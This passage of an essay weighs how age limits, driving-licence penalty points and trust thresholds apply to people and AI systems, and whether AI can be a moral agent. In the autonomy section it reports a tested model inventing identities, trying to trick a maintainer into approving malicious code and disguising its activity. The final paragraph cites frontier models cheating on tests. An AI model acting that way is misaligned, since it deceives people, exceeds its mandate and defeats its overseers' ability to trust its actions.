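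Those studies fit the modest version of the no-boundary claim, although someone who believes in a natural boundary might also find encouragement in them. Reasoning reaches adult levels at around sixteen on average, which is a fact about people and not a convention. But sixteen is only roughly where one ability stops growing. Agency can't begin there, because a ten-year-old can already recognise many moral reasons and act on them. Self-restraint reaches adult levels some years later, and there is no better reason to treat agency as complete at one age than at the other.

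The examples of medieval armour, the Vietnam War and Swedish gangs confirm that the claim that age limits follow from their purposes is a poor account of how the limits were set. We can still use the claim as a standard for judging them. By that standard, we can object to ending child support at eighteen, because the support is for education, which often lasts longer. We can also object to a licensing scheme that lets people skip every stage by waiting.

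Franklin-Hall's argument shows that such a purpose need not involve ability. A country may keep seventeen-year-olds in education to improve the rest of their lives, while believing that they are as competent as their parents. An age limit alone therefore doesn't show that the people below it are lesser agents, or even that the legislature thought they were.

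## What do accumulated traffic violations show about withdrawing trust?

People usually get a driving licence by reaching a certain age and passing a test, but keeping it depends on how they drive. In many countries, one minor offence brings only a fine and penalty points, but a driver who collects enough points loses the licence.

### Penalty points in Great Britain

The UK Government's *Penalty points (endorsements)* lists the points for each offence, on a scale from 1 to 11.

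| Offence | Points |
|---|---|
| Ignoring a red light | 3 |
| Driving with a defective tyre | 3 |
| Speeding | 3 to 6 |
| Careless driving | 3 to 9 |
| Failing to stop after an accident | 5 to 10 |
| Driving without insurance | 6 to 8 |

Under the *Road Traffic Offenders Act 1988*, a court must normally disqualify a driver for at least six months once they reach twelve points. The minimum is a year for someone with one other recent disqualification, and two years for someone with more. The court can shorten or waive the ban if it would cause exceptional hardship, but it may not consider ordinary hardship or a claim that the offences were not serious.

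Points count towards the twelve only if the driver committed the offence within three years of the latest one, according to the Sentencing Council's *Driving disqualification*, a guideline for judges and magistrates. The offence stays on the driver's record for longer, usually four years but eleven for drink-driving (*How long endorsements stay on your driving record*).

New drivers lose their licence if they get six points within two years of passing the test, so two ordinary speeding offences are enough. They become learners again and must pass both the theory and practical tests to regain a full licence. Experienced drivers who reach twelve points have to serve a ban, but take another test only if the court orders one.

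Points serve as evidence about the driver, as a deterrent and as a punishment. The Sentencing Council describes the hardship of losing a licence as part of the deterrent, and tells courts to consider punishment and public protection when setting the length of a ban. Northern Ireland has a similar system, and its official information service, nidirect, says that accumulating points warns drivers that they risk a ban. If points were only evidence, a secret record would work just as well. But a deterrent works only if drivers know about it, and a punishment should fit what they did, regardless of how they are likely to drive in future.

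### What a record is evidence of

Suppose 90 per cent of drivers are careful and commit 0.1 detected violations a year on average, while the other 10 per cent are careless and commit 1.0. Suppose also that violations follow a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate. If someone's average over a period is *m*, the probability of exactly *k* violations is *e*^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!. Over three years, *m* is 0.3 for careful drivers and 3 for careless ones. Among 10,000 drivers, we should then expect roughly these numbers:

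| Violations in three years | Careful drivers | Careless drivers | Probability that a driver with this record is careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,667 | 50 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 149 | 7% |
| 2 | 300 | 224 | 43% |
| 3 | 30 | 224 | 88% |
| 4 or more | 2 | 353 | 99% |

Most drivers with one violation are careful, because careful drivers greatly outnumber careless ones. But careless drivers commit violations at ten times the rate of careful drivers, so each further violation multiplies the odds that a driver is careless by ten. Three violations are therefore strong evidence of carelessness.

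The rule for hiring a lifeguard also applies here. If leaving a careless driver on the road is as bad as suspending a careful one, we should draw the line at three violations. If it is between about 1.3 and 13 times as bad, we should draw the line at two, so we don't need to estimate the ratio precisely. A line at three suspends 577 careless drivers and 32 careful ones, while a line at two suspends 801 careless drivers and 332 careful ones.

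In Britain, four ordinary speeding offences add up to twelve points. On these figures, a driver with four violations is almost certainly careless, and waiting for the fourth makes sense only if suspending a careful driver is more than seven times as bad as leaving a careless one on the road. A likelier reason for waiting is that the first nine points also serve as warnings, giving drivers a chance to change.

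The expiry of points also makes little sense if people never change. Suppose a woman commits three violations in three years and none in the next three. If she was either careful or careless throughout, her full record implies a 33 per cent chance that she is careless. A court that ignores the first three years would put the chance at 0.7 per cent, the same as for anyone with a clean three-year record. Unless many careless drivers improve, wiping out old points therefore makes drivers look safer than the evidence suggests. Expiry is easier to justify if points are part of a punishment, because punishments ought to end.

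The example assumes two sharply different groups, but real drivers vary more gradually. If careless drivers committed only three times as many violations as careful ones, three violations would make someone 62 per cent likely to be careless instead of 88 per cent. Violations matter mainly because they predict crashes, and they predict them imperfectly. *Driving offences and risk of subsequent crash in novice drivers* cites research from Michigan in which young drivers with an offence in the previous year had a 40 per cent higher risk of crashing. *Predicting Crashes Using Traffic Offences* compares studies in which the correlation between offences and crashes was 0.45 for a group of older American drivers and 0.01 for Australian motorcyclists. A bad record is a reason to trust someone less, but many people with bad records will never seriously hurt anyone.

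### Distance, policing and gravity

A simple count of violations can be badly misleading about people who drive a lot. Suppose couriers drive four times as far as other people and their violations rise in proportion. About 12 per cent of careful couriers would then have three or more violations in three years, compared with 0.4 per cent of careful drivers generally. Careless couriers would average twelve violations in the same period. If one courier in ten is careless, a courier with exactly three violations has only about a 0.2 per cent chance of being careless, so a count that would weigh heavily against an ordinary driver is evidence that a courier is careful.

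Violations per year are a better guide to the total danger a driver creates, because a courier who drives four times as far as another driver also has four times as many chances to hit somebody. But if losing a licence is supposed to reflect badly on someone, we want to know how careful they are, and violations per mile are a better guide to that.

Uneven policing distorts the count in a similar way, but the extra violations don't reflect extra danger. If police in one town detect twice the share of violations that police elsewhere do, a driver there with three violations is 33 per cent likely to be careless, rather than 88 per cent. *The Association between Regional Environmental Factors and Road Trauma Rates*, which covers ten years of crashes in British Columbia, found more recorded contraventions in places with more crashes, and suggests as one possible explanation that authorities issue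 more penalties where there are more crashes or heavier traffic. Someone's record may therefore depend partly on where they drive. If police stop members of one ethnic group more often, those people will also lose their licences on weaker evidence.

More serious offences carry more points, but an offence can be serious without revealing much about how someone drives. Two convictions for driving without insurance bring at least twelve points, while ignoring three red lights brings nine. Yet someone who twice failed to renew his insurance may drive well. Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño (2012), in *Driving licenses based on points systems*, note that some road-safety experts consider graded points unreliable because the grading is subjective.

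### Do points make people drive more safely?

If penalties deter, people should drive more safely after receiving one. Redelmeier, Tibshirani and Evans tested this in *Traffic-law enforcement and risk of death from motor-vehicle crashes* (2003), using the records of 8,975 licensed drivers in Ontario who were involved in fatal crashes over eleven years. They compared each driver's record in the month before the crash with the same month a year earlier. Because they compared drivers only with themselves, stable traits such as temperament could not explain any difference between the two months.

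More drivers had a conviction in the earlier month (204) than in the month just before the crash (135). The numbers should have been about equal if convictions made no difference. Excluding the six drivers who had one in both months leaves 198 and 129, which implies that the risk of a fatal crash was about 35 per cent lower in the month after a conviction. The benefit was much smaller by two months and no longer statistically significant by three or four.

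The risk was 51 per cent lower after speeding convictions that carried points, but no lower after those that carried none. The points may not have caused this difference, since the convictions that carried them probably involved worse speeding and higher fines.

Australian studies suggest the opposite. *Relationship between penalties for road traffic infringements and crash risk in Queensland* (2015) used the same kind of design and found that drivers were up to three times as likely to crash in the month after an infringement as in a comparable period a year earlier. It suggests that penalties may indicate periods of risky driving. *Road traffic infringements and crash risk* (2018) similarly found that drivers aged forty and over in Victoria were more likely to have received an infringement just before a crash than in a comparable period.

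The difference may be partly due to timing. A conviction can come weeks after the offence, when a risky period may already have ended. If the Australian records are dated from the offence itself, they would capture more of that period. In any case, the Australian findings weaken the case for points as a deterrent but not as evidence, because they suggest that a recent violation is a sign that a driver is currently dangerous.

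Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño combined the results of 26 studies of points systems introduced across a whole country or region, and found that accidents, deaths and injuries initially fell by 15 to 20 per cent. The benefit lasted about sixteen months on average. Their estimate may be too high, because they averaged the logarithms of the percentage reductions, which leaves out any result showing an increase. Alonso, Faus and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Point-based License Systems on Road Safety*, reviewed 26 studies and estimated smaller reductions of 10 per cent in deaths and 9 per cent in non-fatal injuries. Governments often launch points systems with publicity campaigns and extra policing, which makes it hard to tell how much of the benefit is due to points.

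Mexico City is an exception because in 2019 it replaced fines with points instead of adding points to fines. *Evaluation of road safety policies and their enforcement in Mexico City, 2015–2019* found no effect on the total number of collisions, but the trends in deaths and injury collisions got worse. This is weak evidence against points, because the city made other changes at the same time and the data end in December 2019. Still, it suggests that points may not be a good substitute for fines.

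The early benefit of points wears off, which suggests that they work more by deterring drivers than by removing careless ones from the road. Drivers seem to be cautious at first and then learn how rarely the police catch anyone. If points worked mainly by removing careless drivers, the benefit should grow as more of them reached the limit. Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño also blame weak enforcement. *Traffic offending and deterrence* reports that in Victoria, points appeared to work for first-time offenders but not for repeat offenders, who are the most likely to reach the limit.

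### Why keeping a licence can be easier than getting one

The admission threshold is the level of ability at which someone first gets a permission, and the withdrawal threshold is the level of bad record at which they lose it. There are good reasons not to make the two match, even though it might seem consistent to take away people's licences as soon as we would no longer give them one.

One reason is that losing a licence is usually worse than waiting for one. Suppose the harm from an unsafe driver on the road is 6. The harm from failing a competent learner is 1, because she has to wait and retake the test, while the harm from taking a licence from a competent driver is 4, because she has chosen a job and a home that depend on it. Under the earlier cost rule, a learner should get a licence only if she is at least 86 per cent likely to be competent (6/7), while a driver should keep hers until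 that probability falls below 60 per cent (6/10). Someone who is 70 per cent likely to be competent should therefore keep a licence she already has, but not receive a new one.

This favours people who already have licences, and a learner at 70 per cent might reasonably complain that she is as good as many drivers on the road. The justification is that she has less to lose than they do, though this may not be true if she needs a licence to take a job.

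The two thresholds also rely on different evidence. A driving test shows what someone can do for less than an hour with an examiner in the car, while a record shows what they do over several years when they mostly think nobody is watching. A man who loses his licence for speeding could probably pass the test the next day, because he is able to drive safely and the test can't reveal that he doesn't reliably do so.

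The lower limit for new drivers fits this reasoning. They have had less time to build their lives around driving, and we know less about them. Suppose 30 per cent of new drivers are careless, instead of 10 per cent, and the violation rates are the same as before. A new driver with two violations in two years is then 88 per cent likely to be careless, about as likely as a driver with three violations in three years in the original example. So the stricter limit, like graduated licensing, allows for beginners' inexperience, and needn't mean that we expect better driving from them.

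### Suspended drivers are still responsible

A driver who loses her licence is still as much a moral agent as before. She can still make promises, sign contracts and deserve blame, and the law still expects her to obey the ban. Driving while disqualified is a crime with a maximum sentence of six months in prison. Under the Sentencing Council's *Drive whilst disqualified* (2017), courts treat offenders as more culpable if they drive soon after the ban begins, obtain a vehicle during it, or drive for payment. Age or immaturity can reduce the sentence if it affects the offender's responsibility.

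These rules make sense only if a disqualified driver can still respond to reasons. A ban relies on her to understand it and stay off the road, because nobody physically prevents her from driving. The court has stopped trusting her to drive safely, but it still trusts her to some extent to obey the ban. That trust is sometimes misplaced. Redelmeier and colleagues counted another 4,861 suspended drivers in fatal crashes, and found no sign that convictions made these drivers safer. They mention a hard core of problem drivers who keep driving without a licence.

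People can also lose a licence through no fault of their own, for example because their eyesight fails. Someone who loses her licence this way may be an excellent moral agent who never broke a traffic law, but she is no more allowed to drive than the habitual speeder. The loss of a permission therefore doesn't show how much of a moral agent someone is, or even whether they are to blame.

A driver can deserve both less blame and less trust. If a man keeps checking his phone at the wheel because of a compulsion that fines and warnings barely affect, Coates and Swenson would blame him less than someone who does it out of boredom and could easily stop. But we should also trust him less, because he is more likely to do it again. If a points system uses a single number both to punish drivers and to protect the public, that number cannot be right for both purposes in his case.

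### Does adding up small faults punish character?

Suppose a speed camera catches Owen and Priya each driving at 36 miles per hour in a 30 zone, and each gets three points. Priya had no points before, but Owen had nine, so he also loses his licence for six months. Since they committed the same offence, the court can seem to be punishing Owen for being a bad driver, or punishing him again for earlier offences for which he has already paid fines.

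One reply is that a ban isn't a punishment. We can stop lending money to a friend who never pays it back without wanting to make him suffer. Likewise, the state can stop trusting Owen to drive because his record suggests that he is dangerous. This would be a good defence of a purely protective system, but that system would let Owen show that he is safe, perhaps by proving that he drives 60,000 miles a year. It would also end the ban when he became safe enough, not after a fixed period. British courts impose a minimum ban, partly to deter and punish, so this reply alone can't justify what they do.

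A better reply is that Owen's latest offence differs from Priya's regardless of character. He knew he had nine points, so he had been warned of the consequences and had more reason to watch his speed. We judge people the same way in private life. Someone who forgets to feed a neighbour's cat for the fourth time, after three complaints, has behaved worse than someone who forgets once.

But the warning doesn't justify every ban. Owen's points may have come from a defective tyre, a missed red light and an unsafe load, none of which warned him specifically about his speed. Or he may have missed a speed sign behind an overgrown hedge, which no warning would have helped him see. A court could fairly treat a fourth deliberate offence as worse than a first, but six months without a licence is much harder to justify as a punishment for a fourth innocent lapse.

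Points systems don't punish character in the most objectionable sense, since a reckless man whom the police never catch keeps his licence, and one who improves will eventually have no points. The objection is still a good one against fixed punitive bans for people whose offences were all minor. It is weaker against the British rule for new drivers, who lose their licences at only six points. They can drive as learners straight away and get a full licence back by passing the tests again, which suits a beginner who lacks skill. Owen can probably drive well when he wants to, so it might be better to let him keep his licence on condition that he uses a device that limits his speed than to retest or ban him.

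## Can an AI system be a moral agent to some degree?

Having permission to act is separate from being a moral agent. A disqualified driver is still a moral agent, and a company can let an AI system send emails or spend money before anyone has decided whether it is one. If the abilities behind moral agency come in degrees, an AI system might have some of them to some extent. But moral agency may also have an all-or-nothing requirement, such as consciousness. If AI systems don't meet it, they are not moral agents to any degree, however much their other abilities improve.

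### Agents without minds

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders's 2004 article *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* makes the best-known early case for artificial moral agents. Fourie (2026) sets out the article's three criteria for agency in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*. An agent is interactive, meaning that it and its environment act on each other; autonomous, meaning that it can change its own state without something outside prompting the change; and adaptable, meaning that it can change the rules by which its state changes. Floridi and Sanders thought that such an agent could be a moral agent without free will or mental states.

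They also thought it could be accountable without being responsible. If a program that sorts loan applications starts rejecting everyone from one district, people can modify, disconnect or delete it without supposing that it deserves to suffer.

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, reply that these measures are just what cybersecurity teams do to any harmful software. We don't hold a fly responsible by swatting it. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that some authors use "artificial moral agent" in an undemanding sense, borrowed from software engineering, in which questions of responsibility don't arise.

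These replies seem right. Floridi and Sanders give good reasons to monitor and correct machines that do harm, but moral agency in the usual sense requires the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A bacterium can adapt to its surroundings, but it can't recognise a moral reason not to make people ill.

A stricter version of their distinction may still be useful. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) separates agents whose actions can be morally wrong from agents who can also be responsible for what they do. Semler thinks that AI systems could in principle be agents of both kinds, but that existing ones are neither.

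### Does moral agency require consciousness?

Many philosophers think moral agency requires phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience, such as the way pain feels. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, describe the philosopher Kenneth Himma's view that a moral agent must be able to deliberate rationally and understand moral requirements, and that both abilities depend on consciousness. Others argue that nobody can understand why an act is wrong without feeling moral emotions. On that view, a being that had never felt anything might use the word "cruel" correctly without understanding what is bad about cruelty.

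Semler answers by examining each ability that moral agency requires. Acting for a reason requires beliefs, desires and intentions, and these often involve no particular feeling. A person's belief that Switzerland is a country can lead her to pack her passport, but holding that belief doesn't feel like anything. She can also want a marker pen to write on a whiteboard without feeling any longing for one. Having a moral concept requires the ability to apply it in sophisticated ways and to tell moral rules from conventions. For concepts such as equality, it is hard to see what experience would add. Semler accepts that a moral agent needs access consciousness, meaning that information in one part of its mind is available to other parts, such as memory and reasoning, but a being could have this without feeling anything.

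One difficulty is that Kaitlyn and Thea are both conscious. Thea wants the pen because she wants to teach, and perhaps she wants to teach because some things feel worthwhile to her. A being that felt nothing might have no wants at all. Semler replies that it is unclear whether a feeling of fulfilment is part of wanting something, since Thea doesn't have that feeling while she wants the pen.

It is harder to tell whether moral understanding requires consciousness. A doctor born without the ability to feel pain could learn what pain does to her patients and treat it as a reason to give them an anaesthetic. This suggests that a moral agent needn't have felt every harm it understands. But the doctor has presumably felt grief and fear, so her case doesn't show that someone could understand harm without ever having felt anything. Semler's examples therefore don't refute the consciousness requirement,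 though it remains unproven.

Philosophers have proposed several conditions for moral agency, and consciousness is the one most likely to exclude AI systems altogether. Even if moral agency requires consciousness, there is no agreed way to find out whether any AI system is conscious.

A non-conscious moral agent might also be unsuitable for some moral decisions. *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)* (Semler, 2025) argues that such an agent would lack feelings and differ from us in moral status, and that these differences affect its relationships and responsibility. For instance, a system might be right about which of two patients should receive a kidney, but it could not feel regret towards the other patient's family.

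### Is an AI system autonomous enough?

Formosa and colleagues place autonomy on a spectrum. A self-driving car is near the bottom. It has some autonomy because it can choose a route by itself, unlike a remote-controlled toy. Some adults are at the top because they set their own goals, have a good range of options, and can examine and revise their values.

Formosa and colleagues also put current AI systems near the bottom. Developers impose values on these systems through training, and the systems can't critically revise those values. Formosa and colleagues compare the systems in this respect to people who grew up under severe oppression.

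But we don't usually deny that such people are moral agents. A woman who grew up in a strict sect and has never questioned its teachings can still keep her promises, and we can blame her if she breaks them. Full autonomy is too much to require of a moral agent, and most twelve-year-olds would lack it too.

An incident that Fourie describes casts doubt on Formosa and colleagues' further claim that current systems lack even the basic agency of a bacterium because they pursue pre-programmed objectives within rigid limits. The UK's AI Security Institute reported the incident in August 2026, when it was testing Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic had not yet released. In pursuit of its assigned goal, the model researched the maintainers of a piece of software, invented several identities, and tried to trick one maintainer into approving malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier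 activity to look harmless. Nobody had programmed these steps. The incident shows that the model was very flexible in how it pursued its goal, but not that it could question the goal.

Formosa and colleagues allow that future AI systems could have a limited form of moral agency without consciousness. They illustrate this with three toasters. An ordinary toaster can burn your hand, so it has moral effects. A better one has a warning light because its designer cared about burns. A third, imaginary toaster turns on its light because it has worked out that it ought to warn you. It can deliberate about moral questions, but only those involving toast. A system that could identify and weigh moral considerations in a wide range of unfamiliar cases might be a moral agent to a limited degree. They concede that its apparent deliberation might only be sophisticated pattern matching.

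### Free will without mystery

Another traditional condition is free will. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that a being has free will if it meets three conditions:

- It is an intentional agent, which acts on beliefs and goals.
- It has more than one possible action to choose from.
- Its beliefs, goals and intentions make the difference to what it does. For example, a committee member's intention to vote yes makes the difference if she would not have raised her hand without it, and would still have raised her hand with it in slightly different circumstances.

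List suggests testing whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether we need to assume that it does to explain its behaviour well. A mechanical explanation of a thermostat is simpler than saying that it "wants" the room to be warm, and just as good. List says the same of a chess computer. If a system is so complex that we can explain what it does only in terms of its goals and options, we have good reason to think it really has them.

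List answers the objection that computers follow fixed rules and so could never do anything other than what they do. He argues that this is true only of the physical details. The exact state of a system's circuits allows only one action, but several may be open to it if we describe it by its goals and beliefs. He thinks the same is true of people and their brains.

List treats our need to explain a system's behaviour by its goals as evidence of free will, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. Free will doesn't consist in that need, so a system's freedom doesn't depend on our ignorance. If engineers later managed to explain the behaviour without mentioning goals, they might show that we had been wrong to credit the system with free will, but they wouldn't have removed any free will it had.

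Whether current systems meet even the first condition is disputed. Semler's thesis argues that they have no mental states and so cannot act intentionally. List is more open to the idea, citing research that found consistent representations of places and times inside language models. The two disagree partly about what beliefs are and partly about what these systems contain, and experiments can settle only the second question.

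List says that free will may come in degrees, since one system can have more options or more control than another. Free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient. Great apes probably have free will in List's sense, but they largely lack the capacity for moral thought that responsibility also requires. An AI system could likewise meet List's three conditions for free will without being morally responsible.

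### Punishing something that can be redesigned

Schmitz and Bryson propose a condition for moral agency that concerns institutions more than minds. A clerk who wrongly refuses someone a benefit answers to a manager, who ultimately answers to elected politicians. This accountability works because people care about their rank, pay and liberty, and can't easily stop caring. Designers can make an AI system respond to incentives, but they can just as easily make it stop, and its operators can delete its memory of any penalty. Schmitz and Bryson conclude that we can't assume such systems are moral agents, and that only humans should be held responsible.

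This is a strong argument about how to run a public office. If a benefits office blames its software for wrongful refusals, nobody there has much reason to do better. Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement that loses responsibility in this way.

Schmitz and Bryson's argument is weaker as an argument about what moral agency is. Suppose a drug removed a woman's fear of punishment, but she still saw that stealing was wrong and didn't steal. She would be as much a moral agent as before, and we might even admire her for needing no threat. Their conclusion also depends on the assumption that the purpose of holding anyone responsible is to maintain or improve society. Someone who thinks people should be blamed because they deserve it could reject that assumption.

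A more serious problem is that people can redesign these systems. If an operator can replace a system's values overnight, its commitment to honesty lasts only as long as the operator wants it to. It may also be unclear what would be responsible tomorrow for a promise the system made today. But this too is a matter of degree. Brain injuries and indoctrination can change people's values, and engineers might build a system whose values were very hard to change. Schmitz and Bryson reply that such a system would still be unsuitable for government, partly because a bureaucracy benefits from employing people with different moral outlooks. That is a reason not to use such a system in government, but it doesn't show that the system isn't a moral agent.

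Answerability can also mean being able to justify what one did. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) proposes testing this by asking critical questions about each step of a model's moral argument, on the theory that an imitation of reasoning should fail under such questioning. This is a sensible test, but a model could pass it by giving reasons that did not lead to its conclusion, just as a good barrister can defend a verdict with arguments that are not why he believes it.

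### Performance and competence

In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and other researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities distinguish moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers, and it is competent if it gives them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. A student who has memorised the answers to an ethics exam performs well but may not be competent.

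A paper co-authored by Joshua May identifies three obstacles to testing whether AI models are morally competent. First, a model may reproduce moral reasoning from its training data, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports as "the facsimile problem". Second, moral questions depend on many details, and a competent model must tell which ones are relevant. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it keeps a surprise party secret, while the day of the week makes no difference (UAB Reporter, 2026). Third, moral norms vary between cultures. The paper recommends asking models unfamiliar questions and repeating them with changes that should affect the answer and changes that shouldn't. May doesn't think current systems are morally competent but thinks future ones might be.

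Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that they focused mainly on whether models agreed with human judgements about carefully chosen scenarios. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) set a harder test than most earlier work, covering five abilities: identifying the morally relevant features of a situation, weighing them, linking them to moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgement, and noticing when more information is needed.

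MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports that GPT-4o beat non-expert humans on four of the five measures when Kilov and colleagues used standard scenarios. When they used new scenarios that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than the humans. The standard scenarios may have helped the models by highlighting what mattered. Much stronger models have since replaced those in the study, so the result is better evidence about how to test models than about what they can do now.

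More recent evidence is mixed. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined a test in which models discuss moral dilemmas and an automated judge marks the answers against checklists written by philosophers. Three leading models had mentioned only about 70 per cent of what was on the checklists. When Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write a checklist for each dilemma themselves, the models' checklists covered between 83.6 and 89.0 per cent of the philosophers' points and added many others. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' checklists broke the test's rule about generality, and that rewriting them raised the models' original scores by an average of 18.4 points.

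This is good evidence that the original test underestimated the models. It is weaker evidence of skill in moral reasoning, because a small model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, covered 86.2 per cent of the points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the three leading models. LLaMA scored only 53.5 for discussing the dilemmas, compared with 71.9 for Gemini. Even weak models seem to list considerations well, and this may be little evidence of how well they can weigh them.

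Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested something close to weighing in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They gave five models pairs of wrongs, such as an act of disloyalty and an act of desecration, and asked which was worse. No ranking can explain a model's choices if they form a cycle, as the comparisons of Ada, Ben and Cora did.

Each of the five models judged six groups of pairs twice, with the order of the two wrongs in each pair reversed the second time, which gave twelve sets of choices per model and sixty in all. In 36 of the sixty sets, the model's choices fitted a single ranking at least weakly. In only 8 did it follow a ranking at least 90 per cent of the time on every pair. For 26 of the thirty combinations of model and group, reversing the order changed the model's ranking or the way its choices failed to fit one. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent model, and its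 choices fitted a ranking in ten of its twelve sets.

Averaging hid most of this instability. When Wasson and colleagues combined each model's answers, four of the five models appeared to have stable rankings, which were very similar to each other. But people also give inconsistent answers to moral questions when the order changes. The models also had to answer immediately, without the step-by-step reasoning that current systems use for difficult questions, so the study shows that their immediate answers are unreliable but not how consistent they would be if they reasoned first.

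### Why there may be no answer to "how much?"

Together, these tests suggest that AI systems' abilities are very uneven. The Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* says current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. This could be true even if the systems are much easier to mislead. Zhu and Lazar cite a study in which irrelevant emotional details changed models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases.

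Ruth is a sensible woman who has never studied ethics. When she and an AI model are asked whether to tell a dying friend an upsetting truth, the model lists fifteen considerations and Ruth thinks of four. But Ruth is more consistent than the model, giving the same answer the next day and when the two options are described in a different order. Since each is better at one ability, there may be no answer to which of them is more of a moral agent, just as there was none for some of the teenagers considered earlier.

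The unevenness also matters for Fischer and Ravizza's account of responsibility, which requires people to recognise reasons in a pattern that makes sense. A model that reverses its verdict when two options swap places does not show such a pattern, at least on that question, even if it names every relevant reason. In children, the abilities to explain a moral idea and to apply it consistently mostly grow together, so a child who can explain why lying is wrong can usually apply the idea fairly steadily. We can't infer one ability from the other in an AI system, because its training may have improved them at very different rates.

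Gradualists can accept all this and say that current systems have some of the abilities behind moral agency, a few of them to a high degree, without giving each system an overall score. Whether this makes any system a moral agent to a small degree depends on the unsettled questions about consciousness and mental states. If Semler is right that current systems have no beliefs or desires, they don't act for reasons, and their ability to produce an impressive list of considerations isn't a sign of moral agency.

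### Legal agency is a separate question

A legislature doesn't have to settle these questions before deciding how the law should treat AI systems. Fourie classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. This gives eight combinations, which differ in how widely people accept them.

| Possible agent | Legal agency | Moral agency |
|---|---|---|
| Individual human | Conventional | Conventional |
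| Group of humans, such as a nation | Contested | Contested |
| Non-human collective, such as a company | Conventional | Contested |
| Non-human individual, such as an animal or AI system | Controversial | Controversial |

Fourie also separates legal agency from legal personhood. A newborn baby is a legal person because she can hold rights, such as a right to inherit, but she is not yet a legal agent because she can't sign a contract.

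Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI system is a moral agent, but suggests that sufficiently capable ones might some day count as legal agents. This could be useful if a system did serious damage through persistent behaviour that nobody could trace to a particular human decision. Its developers and owners would still be responsible, and its legal agency would add to their responsibility. Schmitz and Bryson, by contrast, say that digital systems can never rationally be treated as legal agents.

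Companies are legal agents even though they have no conscious mind. This works because a company owns things and can be fined, and the fine matters to directors and shareholders who can change what it does. An AI system with no property couldn't pay a fine, so its owner would have to. Fourie replies that employees remain separate legal agents even while they act for their employer, but a court can take away an employee's own savings or freedom. Until AI systems have something comparable to lose, making them legal agents would probably achieve little that stricter liability for their owners could not.

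### Persons who feel nothing

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) also ask whether an AI system could be a person in the political sense, with its own claims to justice. They start from Rawls's view that everyone with enough of two moral powers, a sense of justice and a conception of the good, counts equally, even if some have more of these powers than others.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither of Rawls's two moral powers requires feelings. To have a sense of justice, citizens must understand fair principles, apply them to particular cases, and want to act on them. Some philosophers define wanting something as a disposition to feel pleasure at the prospect of it, and others as a disposition to bring it about. Rawls meant his account of the person to be acceptable to citizens who disagree about such theories, so it can't simply rely on the first definition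 to exclude beings that feel nothing.

Semler tries to show that certain abilities don't depend on consciousness. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar instead rely partly on what a state may assume when its citizens disagree about the mind, so their argument could succeed as political philosophy even if moral agency does require consciousness.

They don't think any current system has the two powers, or that the powers will emerge by accident. A system would need lasting memory, stable dispositions and commitments that it kept over time, and developers would probably have to build these in deliberately.

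Their view conflicts with that of Formosa and colleagues, who suggest that a non-conscious moral agent might have no moral status, because nothing could matter to it. If a system that feels nothing spent ten years compiling a dictionary of a dying language, and its owner deleted the work for fun, Formosa and colleagues would say that the owner may have wronged the people who speak the language, but not the system. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would say that the owner had wronged the system too, if it had both moral powers. They can point out that some wrongs don't depend on feelings, as when someone breaks a promise to a man who dies without finding out. But that man had been able to feel things, so the example doesn't show that a being that never felt anything can be wronged.

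Anyone who finds artificial persons hard to accept could add consciousness to Rawls's requirements for personhood or give up his account of the person. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think both options would impose a contested theory on citizens who reasonably reject it. They tentatively prefer to accept artificial persons and rethink what human and artificial persons would owe each other. They also think it would be a mistake to give both exactly the same rights. Voting would need particular thought, because a system that could make a thousand copies of itself before an election could hardly have a vote for each copy.

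## How should thresholds of competence and trust be set for AI systems?

An AI agent is a system that can take actions, such as sending emails or changing files, as well as produce text. A manager deciding what an agent may do needs to know how often it makes mistakes at each task, how much damage those mistakes do, and what she would lose by not using it. She can make this decision without knowing whether the agent is a moral agent.

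Suppose a shop could use an AI agent to issue refunds and to delete old customer records. Staff time for either job costs $3 per case. A wrong refund costs the shop $40, so the agent is worth using for refunds if it gets fewer than 7.5 per cent of them wrong (3/40). Deleting the wrong record costs $3,000, so the limit for deletions is 0.1 per cent. If the agent gets 1 per cent of both wrong, the shop should let it issue refunds but not delete records, just as the swimming pool could sensibly hire someone as a ticket seller but not as a lifeguard.

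Oversight can change whether the shop should trust the agent with deletions. Suppose an employee could check each deletion for $1 and catch 95 per cent of the mistakes. The shop would then save $2 per case and expect to lose $1.50, for an expected gain of 50 cents. The threshold therefore applies to the agent together with whoever checks its work. The shop might trust the agent to propose deletions but not to carry them out alone.

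A more capable AI system may have to meet a stricter standard, even though we usually give people more freedom as they become more able. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that the consequences of cheating could grow as models improve, even if they cheat no more often. If each of a new system's mistakes does five times as much harm as the old system's did, we can tolerate only a fifth of the old error rate.

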